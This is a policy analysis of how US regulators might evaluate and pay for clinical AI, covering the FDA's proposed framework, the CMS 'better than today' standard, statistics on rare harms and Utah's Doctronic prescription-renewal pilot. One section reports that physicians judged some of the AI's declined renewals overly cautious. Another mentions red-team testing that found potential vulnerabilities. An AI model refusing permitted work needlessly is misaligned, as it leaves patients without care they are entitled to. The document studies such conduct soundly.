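| System that renews prescriptions itself | Acts alone | Depends on the drug and on changes in the patient's health | Benchmarks for agents, shadow deployment, a prospective study and close monitoring |

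The app is probably the safest of the three for most results. But a patient with dangerously high potassium may feel well, and if the app describes the result as slightly raised and suggests asking about it at the next appointment, the patient could die of a heart rhythm problem. A benchmark can show whether the app recognises that result, but only a test with ordinary users can show whether they understand the warning and act on it.

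The dosing tool might not need FDA authorisation if it shows its reasoning and the physician can check it. If it does count as a device, testing the tool alone would miss the risk that a physician who has seen 50 correct suggestions will approve the 51st without reading it. The company could include some wrong doses in a simulation and measure how many the physicians catch.

No physician checks the renewal system's decisions for mistakes before a prescription goes out. Utah is already testing a system of this kind. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would need about 3,000 renewals in a row without a dangerous error. It could gather most of this evidence in shadow deployment, where pharmacists or physicians make the real decisions and reviewers compare them with the system's. This works for renewals because they are frequent and similar,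 but it would be much harder for software that treats rare emergencies.

### Is it like medical school and residency?

Carlton compared benchmarking to earning a medical degree and clinical confirmation to residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow. The comparison reflects both the order of the two steps and the FDA's main argument, that nobody tests a new doctor on every case they might meet.

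The comparison with medical training is less convincing as a reason for trust. A medical degree requires years of contact with patients as well as exams, and in a residency of at least three years, supervisors correct trainees and gradually give them more independence. Shadow deployment might last weeks, and the software never has to handle the results of its decisions. Testing it on past records involves no new patients at all. A supplier can also replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor remains the same person after qualifying. A fault in a widely used program can affect all its users on the same day, while one doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients.

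Software also has some advantages here. A company can test it on 10,000 simulated emergencies before it is used with patients and repeat the whole test after every update, which no medical school can do with its students.

The comparison also assumes that an exam score means the same thing for a model as for a person. In a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, researchers at Stanford took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A test-taker who understood the medicine should still have done fairly well. The accuracy of six models fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points, which suggests that some of them were partly recognising familiar answers. The models that reason step by step before answering lost the least, so this weakness may be shrinking.

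A second problem is that patients don't describe their symptoms the way exam questions do. In a study published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. Many users left out important details or didn't pick up the right answer when the model gave it. Tests with standard exam questions or simulated patients didn't predict these failures, which is a concern because the FDA is considering simulated patients as a source of test data.

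The participants weren't ill, and all three models were from 2024. A current model would probably ask better questions. But the gap between 95% and 35% came mostly from the conversation, so more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily close it.

Results with clinicians have been better. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians whose software checked their decisions with GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, so the study didn't clearly show that fewer errors led to better health, and OpenAI was studying its own product. Still, the same model seems to have helped trained clinicians but had no measurable benefit for the public. The model's benchmark scores would not reveal that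 difference, which is a strong argument for the FDA's plan to test the finished product with the people who will use it.

### TEMPO: using unauthorised devices in ACCESS

The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI, but it already lets some companies gather evidence after they release a device. Its TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) is for makers of digital health devices, with or without generative AI. The device must be for care that Medicare is expected to cover under ACCESS.

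A company in the pilot can ask for enforcement discretion, under which the FDA agrees not to enforce certain rules against it. According to the law firm Akin, these can include the requirement for authorisation before sale and the rules on investigational devices, which are devices still being studied. In return, the company collects data on how the device performs in ordinary use and shares them with the FDA. The agency allows this because it has decided that the risk is low enough for patients to use the device before it has been found safe and effective, while the company gathers evidence.

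TEMPO covers the same groups of conditions as the original ACCESS tracks. The FDA began taking statements of interest on 2 January 2026, according to McDermott's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins* (2026), and planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each clinical area. It announced the first manufacturer on 22 July in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), more than two weeks after ACCESS began, so the pilot played no part in the ACCESS launch.

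The investigational-device rules normally require a company to get informed consent from people who try an unauthorised device in a study, but the FDA may set these rules aside. Patients must still consent to join ACCESS, though someone can agree to a blood pressure programme without realising that the FDA hasn't authorised the software in it. Companies should tell patients this separately and in plain words.

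The TEMPO data can reveal malfunctions and obvious harm fairly quickly, but they will be much weaker evidence of benefit, for the same reasons as the ACCESS payment data. If the FDA later uses TEMPO data to authorise a device, it should ask for a comparison group.

### What the commenters want

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, care providers and device companies all commented.

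Device makers have mostly argued for building on existing rules. AdvaMed, their main lobby group, told the FDA after an advisory meeting in November 2024 that the agency had enough power to regulate generative AI before and after sale. The American College of Radiology disagreed and asked for updated review routes, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). In a letter to the White House science office, AdvaMed (2025) said its members had been developing AI devices for more than 25 years and asked for "right-sized and clarified" regulation. The argument for building on existing rules is that they already scale with risk, companies know how to follow them, and a separate system for generative AI could treat two equally risky products differently because only one uses the technology.

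The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, takes a similar position in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports using the two factors as a guide to risk, but not as a second classification system. It warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products to fall just on the easier side. It would also drop the word "competency", because passing tests on specific tasks doesn't show that software is competent in the way a person is. The Oxford results support this last objection.

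Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, doubts that the approach is new. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, she says she thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the checks device makers already perform, under other names. She adds that the FDA has offered before to accept less evidence before sale in return for more afterwards, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

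Others want stricter rules. At the November 2024 meeting, a speaker named Steinbrook argued that the FDA should presume that some generative AI devices are Class III, or create tougher routes to market for them, according to the FDA's summary. Companies would then have to prove a device's safety before selling it, generally with clinical trials. This makes sense for a system that treats dangerous conditions on its own, but it would be excessive for an app that explains cholesterol results. At the CTA event, John Whyte of the AMA asked for the same standards of evidence as for other treatments. It is unclear which treatments he meant, and the standards differ between them. New drugs generally need clinical trials, while most Class II devices reach the market without one.

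The argument for stricter rules is strongest where the FDA would accept less evidence before sale. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, while device companies opposed new requirements. If companies want to sell products sooner by promising to monitor them, the FDA needs to be able to enforce that promise and stop sales quickly when the results are bad. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit the agency's existing processes, but those for monitoring may need new legal powers.

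The FDA regulates devices, while the states license doctors. Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over software that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The question hardly matters for an app that explains test results, but a company that wants its software to prescribe medicines may need permission from both the FDA and a state.

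## Is "better than today" a sound safety standard for clinical AI?

Device makers must show the FDA "a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" (Bipartisan Policy Center, *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI*, 2026). CMS has proposed a different test for clinical AI: whether patients do better with it than with the care they get now.

Stephanie Carlton used the phrase at the CTA event while talking about paperwork. According to Fierce Healthcare, she said CMS didn't want to build "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting" and wanted only the data needed to show that the technology works, isn't causing harm and is reaching "a better-than-today standard for patients".

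Those last two aims can conflict. A tool that prevents 100 serious mistakes and causes 10 new ones leaves patients better off overall but still causes harm. The same is true of most drugs and operations, so the standard only makes sense as a test of whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

### The November roadmap

Two months later, CMS put the phrase into an eight-page roadmap as a standard for the safety and effectiveness of AI in clinical settings. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the document, which is a statement of direction rather than a regulation. CMS told Axios that it was meant to show where payment might go next, including through redesigned accountable care organisations and insurance products.

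CMS proposes to pay by results for AI that helps with chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. ACCESS already does this for chronic disease. Paying for screening this way will be harder, because most people screened have nothing wrong with them and the benefit to the others may take years to appear. It may also need permission from Congress. In the final physician payment rule, CMS took the smaller step of clarifying how AI can support prevention during the Annual Wellness Visit, which Medicare already covers.

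The agency also wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. The current tracks work because each condition can be measured by a number, such as a blood pressure reading or a depression score. A family doctor's patient may have a rash or feel tired, and often the right decision is to do nothing. Carlton said in September that the outcomes CMS monitors would depend on whether a payment test covered primary care, specialty care or the total cost of care. For primary care, CMS might have to use something like avoidable hospital stays, which are uncommon for any one patient and depend partly on luck.

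For Medicaid, CMS envisions working with states to test other ways of paying. Paying for yearly results may work less well in Medicaid than in Medicare, because many people lose Medicaid coverage when their income rises and could leave before anyone measures their results.

CMS doesn't want to require anyone to use AI. It would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy where the evidence supports it. It also wants national standards, so that developers don't face different rules in each state. CTA complained to the FDA about similar differences among state, federal and international requirements, and added that there are no standard protocols for proving that a generative AI tool is clinically valid.

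CMS can't override state law by publishing a roadmap, and it may not want to, since Carlton also sees state pilots as a way to evaluate riskier uses. Utah, for example, has given the company Doctronic authority under a pilot project, according to a 2026 AMA resolution. National standards could still help by defining success and harm the same way everywhere, so other states could use Utah's results.

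CMS acknowledges in its roadmap that AI can produce false statements and biased results, and that it creates privacy and security risks. In a passage that Bettelheim quotes, the agency says these risks need active management but should be weighed against the harm patients already suffer from long waits, uneven care and preventable mistakes.

### Why compare AI with present care?

This argument is strong. On its blog, CMS (2026) lists infections, medication errors, maternal deaths and diagnostic mistakes among the common preventable harms in health care. If a clinic misses 5% of serious diagnoses, a program that misses 2% would be an improvement. An agency that insisted on a near-perfect program would leave the clinic's patients with the 5% miss rate.

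Officials also have a reason to be too cautious. If an AI system injures a patient, the patient and the product can be identified, and there may be a lawsuit. But nobody blames the agency for keeping a program off the market when a patient has a stroke while waiting for an appointment that the program could have made unnecessary. Officials who compare AI with present care have to count both harms.

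The idea is also less new to Medicare than it sounds. The reasonable-and-necessary test already requires an item to be at least as good as the alternatives. Read literally, "better than today" is stricter, because it would exclude a program that matched present care at half the cost. Carlton presumably doesn't want that, since she hopes AI will cut costs without lowering quality. CMS should say whether equal quality at a lower price, or with a shorter wait, counts as better.

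Some of the administration's claims go well beyond this argument. On 29 September, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and doctors pushed back, as Landi (2026) reported in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*. That week the consultancy McKinsey said AI could already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Even if Kennedy is right about AI's medical knowledge, the Oxford trial showed that such knowledge doesn't necessarily make patients better off.

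### Whyte's argument on evidence

At the CTA event, Marc Paradis wanted to talk about what AI would soon be able to do, such as detecting a tremor or a change in a patient's voice. John Whyte replied that the discussion should be about "the evidence base that we need to make decisions" on safety and patient outcomes. He argued that AI should meet the same evidence standards as other health care interventions, and added that health care continues over time and often involves more than isolated tasks.

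The point about isolated tasks is a good one, because a test of single decisions would miss some failures that develop over time. A program may choose the right blood pressure drug at every visit and still do badly over two years if patients stop taking their pills and nobody asks why.

In June, when the AMA adopted new policies on AI, Whyte said the technology had "enormous potential" but couldn't replace physician judgment, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). In April he wrote to members of Congress that AI might widen access to mental health resources, but he said these tools lacked consistent safeguards against emotional dependency, misinformation and poor responses in a crisis. Medical Economics reported that he wanted FDA review for any chatbot that diagnoses or treats mental illness. The AMA has an interest in a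 high standard because it represents doctors, who stand to lose work and authority to these products, but that doesn't make the standard wrong. The evidence Whyte asks for is often missing. HFMA says the jury is "largely still out" on whether many wearables and related technologies improve care.

Whyte and CMS agree on more than their September exchange suggested. Both want to judge AI by what happens to patients. Bruce (2026) reported in Becker's Hospital Review that in October the AMA published a framework for AI agents under which AI has to earn clinical authority through evidence. CMS similarly plans to let autonomy grow with the evidence. The AMA also supports risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI, so it doesn't want the same proof for every product.

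"Better than today" is about what to compare AI with, while Whyte is mostly talking about how strong the evidence should be. A randomised trial comparing an AI system with ordinary care would address both concerns. The ACCESS control group provides this kind of comparison, but for the whole package of care rather than the software in it.

They conflict over what to do before such a trial exists. CMS could let patients use a promising tool while it collects evidence, whereas Whyte's rule would make most of them wait. Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that a new tool would prevent 100 serious errors a year, and a 30% chance that it would cause 300. On average, releasing it would prevent 70 errors a year and cause 90, so officials should wait, even though the tool would probably reduce errors.

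But if they could detect the harm and withdraw the tool within three months, the expected harm would fall from 90 errors to about 23, and early release would be the better choice. The argument for releasing AI early therefore depends on how quickly someone would notice that it was hurting people.

### Better than which care?

Patients don't all get the same care today, so whether an AI tool is "better than today" depends on which care it is compared with. In an invented example, 10,000 people have a new symptom, and 500 of them have a condition that needs treatment within days. An AI tool tells people how soon they need care, and it misses 40 of the 500.

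| What the patient would otherwise get | Urgent cases missed or treated too late | Is the tool better? |
|---|---|---|
| A good clinician this week | 25 | No |
| An average clinician this week | 50 | Yes |
| No appointment for six weeks | 200 | Yes, by a wide margin |

All three comparisons are with care that some patients get today. The FDA has suggested the second, a typical clinician, as a possible comparison for generative AI devices. It is a reasonable default for software that would replace a visit, because most patients would otherwise have seen an average clinician. A patient with an excellent doctor would still get worse care by switching to the tool.

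The six-week wait matters in places with few doctors, but it is a very easy standard to beat. A tool that missed 150 of the 500 cases would pass, although it would miss three times as many as the average clinician. If CMS accepted such a tool for everyone, a clinic in a city could use it to replace appointments that patients can now get in two days. A company that relies on this comparison should have to show that its users would have waited, and CMS should limit payment to those patients.

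AI that does better than present care also isn't necessarily the best use of the money. A phone line staffed by nurses might miss 35 of the 500 cases, and a county with no doctors might prefer to pay for the phone line. People there may already be asking a free chatbot about their symptoms. If so, the chatbot is part of present care, and a company charging Medicare should have to do better than the chatbot.

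The comparison will also change over time. If the first tools work, ordinary care will be better in 2030 than in 2026. CMS would then have to raise the standard, or later products could qualify just by being better than care was in 2026.

### Better on average, worse for some patients

An average can hide harm to one group. In another invented example, a diagnostic tool serves 100,000 patients, 10,000 of whom speak little English. Clinicians now make errors in 5% of cases in both groups. The tool interprets fluent speakers accurately but often misinterprets the others.

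| | Errors today | Errors with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 fluent English speakers | 4,500 (5%) | 2,700 (3%) |
| 10,000 who speak little English | 500 (5%) | 900 (9%) |
| All 100,000 patients | 5,000 (5%) | 3,600 (3.6%) |

The tool cuts total errors by 1,400, or 28%, so it passes a test based on the average. But errors rise by 80% among people who speak little English. If the clinic used the tool only for fluent speakers and kept the present arrangement for everyone else, there would be 3,200 errors, fewer than if it used the tool for everyone or for no one. This would also be fairer, since no group would be worse off than today, but the clinic would need to know which patients to keep away from the tool.

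A trial may include too few patients from a particular group to show whether the tool makes more errors for them than present care does. In a trial of 1,000 patients, only about 100 would speak little English. If the tool made 9 errors among them, the margin of error would put its true error rate between roughly 3% and 15%, a range that includes the present 5%. With 1,000 patients from that group and the same share of errors, the range would be about 7% to 11%, which is entirely above the present rate. In a statement on HHS's plans, AMIA (2026), the association for medical informatics specialists, named limited access to representative data as one of the main barriers to clinical AI.

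CMS should require a tool to improve care on average without making it clearly worse for any large group. It can't apply this rule to every small group, because if it checks enough of them, some will look worse by chance. The rule also doesn't require the tool to help everyone equally. If clinicians make errors with 10% of patients who speak little English and 5% of other patients, a tool that lowers those rates to 9% and 3% helps both groups, even though the gap between them grows from 5 percentage points to 6.

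### How many cases does it take to rule out a rare harm?

A study of a few hundred patients can show whether a tool lowers blood pressure, but it is too small to reveal much about an error that kills one patient in 10,000. Such an error could still be a serious problem in a program that millions of people use.

If each case has a probability *p* of a serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm at all in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

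(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the rate, is about 3/*n*. The FDA section's figure of 3,000 renewals came from the same formula.

| Cases with no serious harm | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
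| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A company whose app has handled 300 patients without serious harm can say only that the rate of serious harm is probably below 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases with no serious harm, or about 47,000 if there is one case of serious harm.

A fairly safe product can easily fail this test. If its true rate of harm is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases with no harm. A company would need a much larger sample, or a much safer product, to be confident of passing.

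Showing that AI is better than present care is harder still, because it also requires measuring how often present care causes rare harms. Suppose clinicians cause a certain serious harm in 1 case in 10,000 and an AI system would halve that rate. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 470,000 patients in each group. Nobody will run a trial that large for most products. For rare harms, "better than today" will usually be a judgment based on smaller studies, simulations and close monitoring, and CMS should describe it that way.

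The formula also assumes that the 30,000 cases resemble future ones. They may not if the company changed the underlying model halfway through or tested the product on healthier people than it later treats. And it assumes that clinicians recognise and report every serious harm. If they report only half, a clean record of 30,000 cases rules out only rates above 2 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 10,000.

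### How much should companies report?

These numbers are a problem for Carlton's wish to collect only what is necessary. CMS's public directory of ACCESS participants will list the tools they use alongside their results, according to Manatt's *ACCESS Unlocked*. Those results are good evidence of whether patients are meeting their targets. But if software tells one patient in 5,000 to ignore the signs of a heart attack, the error won't show up in the average blood pressure of the other 4,999.

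Carlton is right that reporting is a burden. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association wrote to the FDA about measuring how AI devices perform in ordinary use (AHA, 2025). It asked that monitoring not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals might lack the staff to manage complex AI systems, according to 24x7 Magazine. Those hospitals often serve the patients with the longest waits, for whom AI might do the most good, and heavy reporting rules could keep those patients from getting it.

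However, someone has to look for harm after a tool goes into use. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, says health systems should make clear who is responsible for a tool's risks throughout its life and adapt as new risks emerge. A small hospital can't do all of this alone. At 200 uses a month, it would need more than 12 years to reach 30,000 cases, but 150 such hospitals could reach that number in a month if they reported in the same way.

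CMS could therefore require a basic report on every tool and detailed investigation only of serious events. The basic report would give the number of cases, the software version, the main patient groups and any suspected serious harm from the tool. Software can record the number of cases and the version automatically. If a tool handled 100,000 cases a month with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, clinicians would investigate about ten events a month across all the hospitals using it.

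CMS shouldn't rely only on companies to find those events, because a company that is paid for good results has little reason to search hard for bad ones. The agency already receives the bills for hospital stays by patients in Original Medicare. It could match them with a list of the patients who used each tool and look for an unexpected rise in admissions. A rise wouldn't prove that the software was to blame, but investigators would know where to look, and hospitals would have no extra forms to fill in.

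## When should a clinician review what an AI system does?

A clinician who checks an AI system's decision before it reaches the patient can stop an error that would otherwise show up only later, in hospital bills. But the check takes time, and clinicians also make mistakes. Three speakers at the CTA event disagreed about when the check is worthwhile.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, chief medical officer of the imaging AI company Aidoc, wanted to keep physicians involved. He described patients who came to his office with a new tremor, or some other change that made a refill unsafe. According to Fierce Healthcare, he said a physician notices this and decides what to do, but "you don't have the context fed into an autonomous system". He supported automation that expands capacity as long as difficult cases can still go to a person. He was recommending the kind of arrangement Aidoc sells, since its products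 mostly flag findings for a physician to read.

Marc Paradis of the consulting firm SIYOM expects AI to detect tremors like these, as well as signs that people can't perceive. One of his examples was hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths of light and could show surgeons differences in tissue that are invisible to the naked eye.

Laura Adams, a senior adviser at the National Academy of Medicine, questioned the assumption that a clinician should always be involved. She said that reviewing every decision could delay care, especially in areas such as image analysis where AI already performs well. She wanted to work out when a clinician's involvement improves the result and when it reduces the benefit of the AI.

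Ehrenfeld and Paradis disagree less than it seems, because Ehrenfeld objects to the limits on what information the system receives, and Paradis expects it to receive more. A phone can already record a tremor with its camera or motion sensor. But a renewal service that only asks questions in a chat won't detect one, however capable its model is, so the need for clinician review depends on what each product collects now. Adams raised the separate problem that a review can do more harm than good even when the clinician has all the facts.

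### Four ways to arrange the review

People often talk as if AI either has a human in the loop or is fully autonomous, but there are at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | When a clinician looks at a case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review before each action | Always, before anything happens to the patient | It is slow, and the reviewer may approve cases without much thought |
| Review of exceptions | Only when the system, the patient or another professional flags the case | Nobody sees the errors the system doesn't recognise |
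| Audit afterwards | After the action, for every case or a sample | It comes too late for the patient in that case |
| No review | Never, unless someone complains | Errors can continue unnoticed |

Only the first of these puts a human in the loop for every patient. Under the others, the AI acts alone in at least some cases, which is the highest level of independence on the FDA's proposed scale. A product can also combine these approaches or move from one to another as evidence accumulates. Utah has been trying to do this with prescription renewals.

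### How Doctronic's system renews a prescription

Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with physicians, began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. A state office there can set aside some rules for a limited time to let companies test AI products. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

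The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the state and the company signed it in October 2025. A renewal has six steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
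3. The system queries Surescripts, a national electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies or new illnesses. It also asks about other medicines and any blood tests the drug requires.
5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a physician.
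6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

A physician also takes over when the information conflicts, the case is complicated, the drug may be causing a problem, or the patient asks for a person. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and a patient can get only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician. In January, Doctronic was charging $4 per renewal and offering a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI didn't clear, according to Medical Economics (2026).

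The original list had 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article first published in JAMA Health Forum. They included common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. The agreement excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and Doctronic chose to leave out injections.

Some drugs on the list can cause serious harm. The blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban can cause serious bleeding, and metoclopramide, a stomach medicine, can cause involuntary movements that are sometimes permanent. The metoclopramide risk is close to Ehrenfeld's example. A patient with a slight twitch around the mouth may not notice it or connect it with a stomach pill, and so may answer "no" when the chatbot asks about side effects.

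Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines, and says about 30% of the problem arises because prescriptions are hard to get, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. These are the company's figures for the whole country, and the pilot hasn't shown how many missed doses it prevents.

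### From full review to sampling

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to review every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI would send renewals directly and physicians would review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and the cases sent to them would be analyzed regularly.

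The state later lengthened the first phase. Physicians must now review renewals in advance for each group of drugs until that group reaches 250 filled prescriptions and the state approves ending advance review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is sensible because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy pills don't show that the system renews blood thinners safely. The original list has nine classes of drug, so if those are the groups, physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

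Even so, by the formula in the previous section, 250 renewals without a serious error show only that the true rate is probably below 1.2%. Up to 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals might be acceptable for vitamins, but not for a blood thinner. Much of the evidence that the system is safe would therefore have to come from the audit of the next 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in this phase, but the signed agreement requires it to check all of them. The state should clarify which is correct, because checking 100 cases instead of 1,000 would provide much weaker evidence of safety.

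### What the first results show

In May, Doctronic published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. Overall, at least one physician found the recommended renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

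The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases and sent them to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and called the other 31% overly cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal and at least one physician agreed | about 698 |
| The AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | about 22 |
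| The AI sent the case to a physician, who agreed with its caution | about 193 |
| The AI sent the case to a physician, who thought it overly cautious | about 87 |

If physicians had reviewed only the exceptions, they would have looked at 280 cases instead of 1,000. But they would have missed all 22 renewals that neither physician supported, because the AI hadn't flagged any of them. Those renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, officials said that the disagreements generally involved mild risk and that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

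The sample was small and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation. A more basic limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a tremor, that information left it out, and the AI and the physicians could reach the same wrong answer. Ehrenfeld's physician saw the tremor because the patient was in the room. A physician who reviews a chat transcript before approving a renewal can't see the patient.

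Access to patients' health records would help with some of this, for example by showing a recent kidney test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require it, and weighs the benefits against how much information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair, since Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so they wouldn't see a tremor either. State officials have since listed better access to records among their improvements to the pilot.

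Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that it knows where the AI was too cautious. This could help many of the 87 patients in the table. But it would change the system that physicians have been testing, so the 97% figure might not apply to the new version. The state should restart its count of 250 reviews after each change of this kind.

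### Security tests and objections from doctors

Utah used outside testers who deliberately tried to make Doctronic's AI system misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. They found potential vulnerabilities, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy with an update from about three months after launch. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that fixed limits prevented the system from dispensing controlled drugs. At that point, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but the office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

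Decisions about when to require review should consider people who try to trick the software, as well as typical users. A determined person can lie to a physician too, but someone who finds a way to trick the software can share it with thousands of others. As long as physicians review the system's work, they provide some protection because they may notice a run of similar requests.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without this may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that officials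 had in effect told the board, "you don't have a say in it". The newspaper reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, were overseeing the programme.

The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It declined to stop the pilot and defended the agreement, under which physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The state has since set up a working group with the board and now sends proposals to outside clinicians before approving them. The board's complaint about the process was justified, and these changes largely address it. The board's medical argument is harder to assess because ordinary refills often don't involve the careful reassessment it describes.

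The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, raised two further objections in June. It wrote that agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't prove the AI is safe to use alone, and that the state should wait for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before removing advance review. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. If physicians tend to approve whatever the AI suggests, the 91% agreement rate overstates how good the AI is, but their review also protects patients less than the College hopes.

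### Where the pilots stand now

Doctronic's test of autonomous prescribing, the best known in the US, was still in its first phase in August 2026, with physicians reviewing every renewal. That phase therefore took up at least most of the agreement's 12 months, which ended in October. The state can grant up to two one-year extensions, but they aren't automatic.

Utah has nevertheless approved other pilots. August AI also renews prescriptions, and Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs that aren't controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Expect Fitness offers physical therapy exercises. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

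The pilot with Nolla Health goes further than renewals because its AI diagnoses acne and prescribes creams for it, so the safeguards are stricter. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it misses none of its mandatory stopping rules across hundreds of cases. Later, physicians must still audit at least 10% of cases each month. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Doctronic's original agreement had no target for how often physicians should agree with the AI and no automatic return to full review, so the state seems to have learned from it.

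The law firm Hooper Lundy says Arizona, Delaware and Texas have similar programmes for testing products under relaxed rules, and it expects disputes between agencies in those states like the dispute in Utah. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona.

### When does a review reduce errors?

Adams's question has a fairly simple mathematical core. Suppose an AI system makes the wrong decision in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors but also wrongly changes a share *w* of the correct decisions. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

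*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors the reviewer adds. Take a reviewer who catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions:

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Caught | Added by the reviewer | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

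The same reviewer nearly halves a poor system's errors but more than doubles a good system's. Review reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*), or about 3.2% here. As AI improves, a growing number of reviewers will add more errors than they remove unless they also get better.

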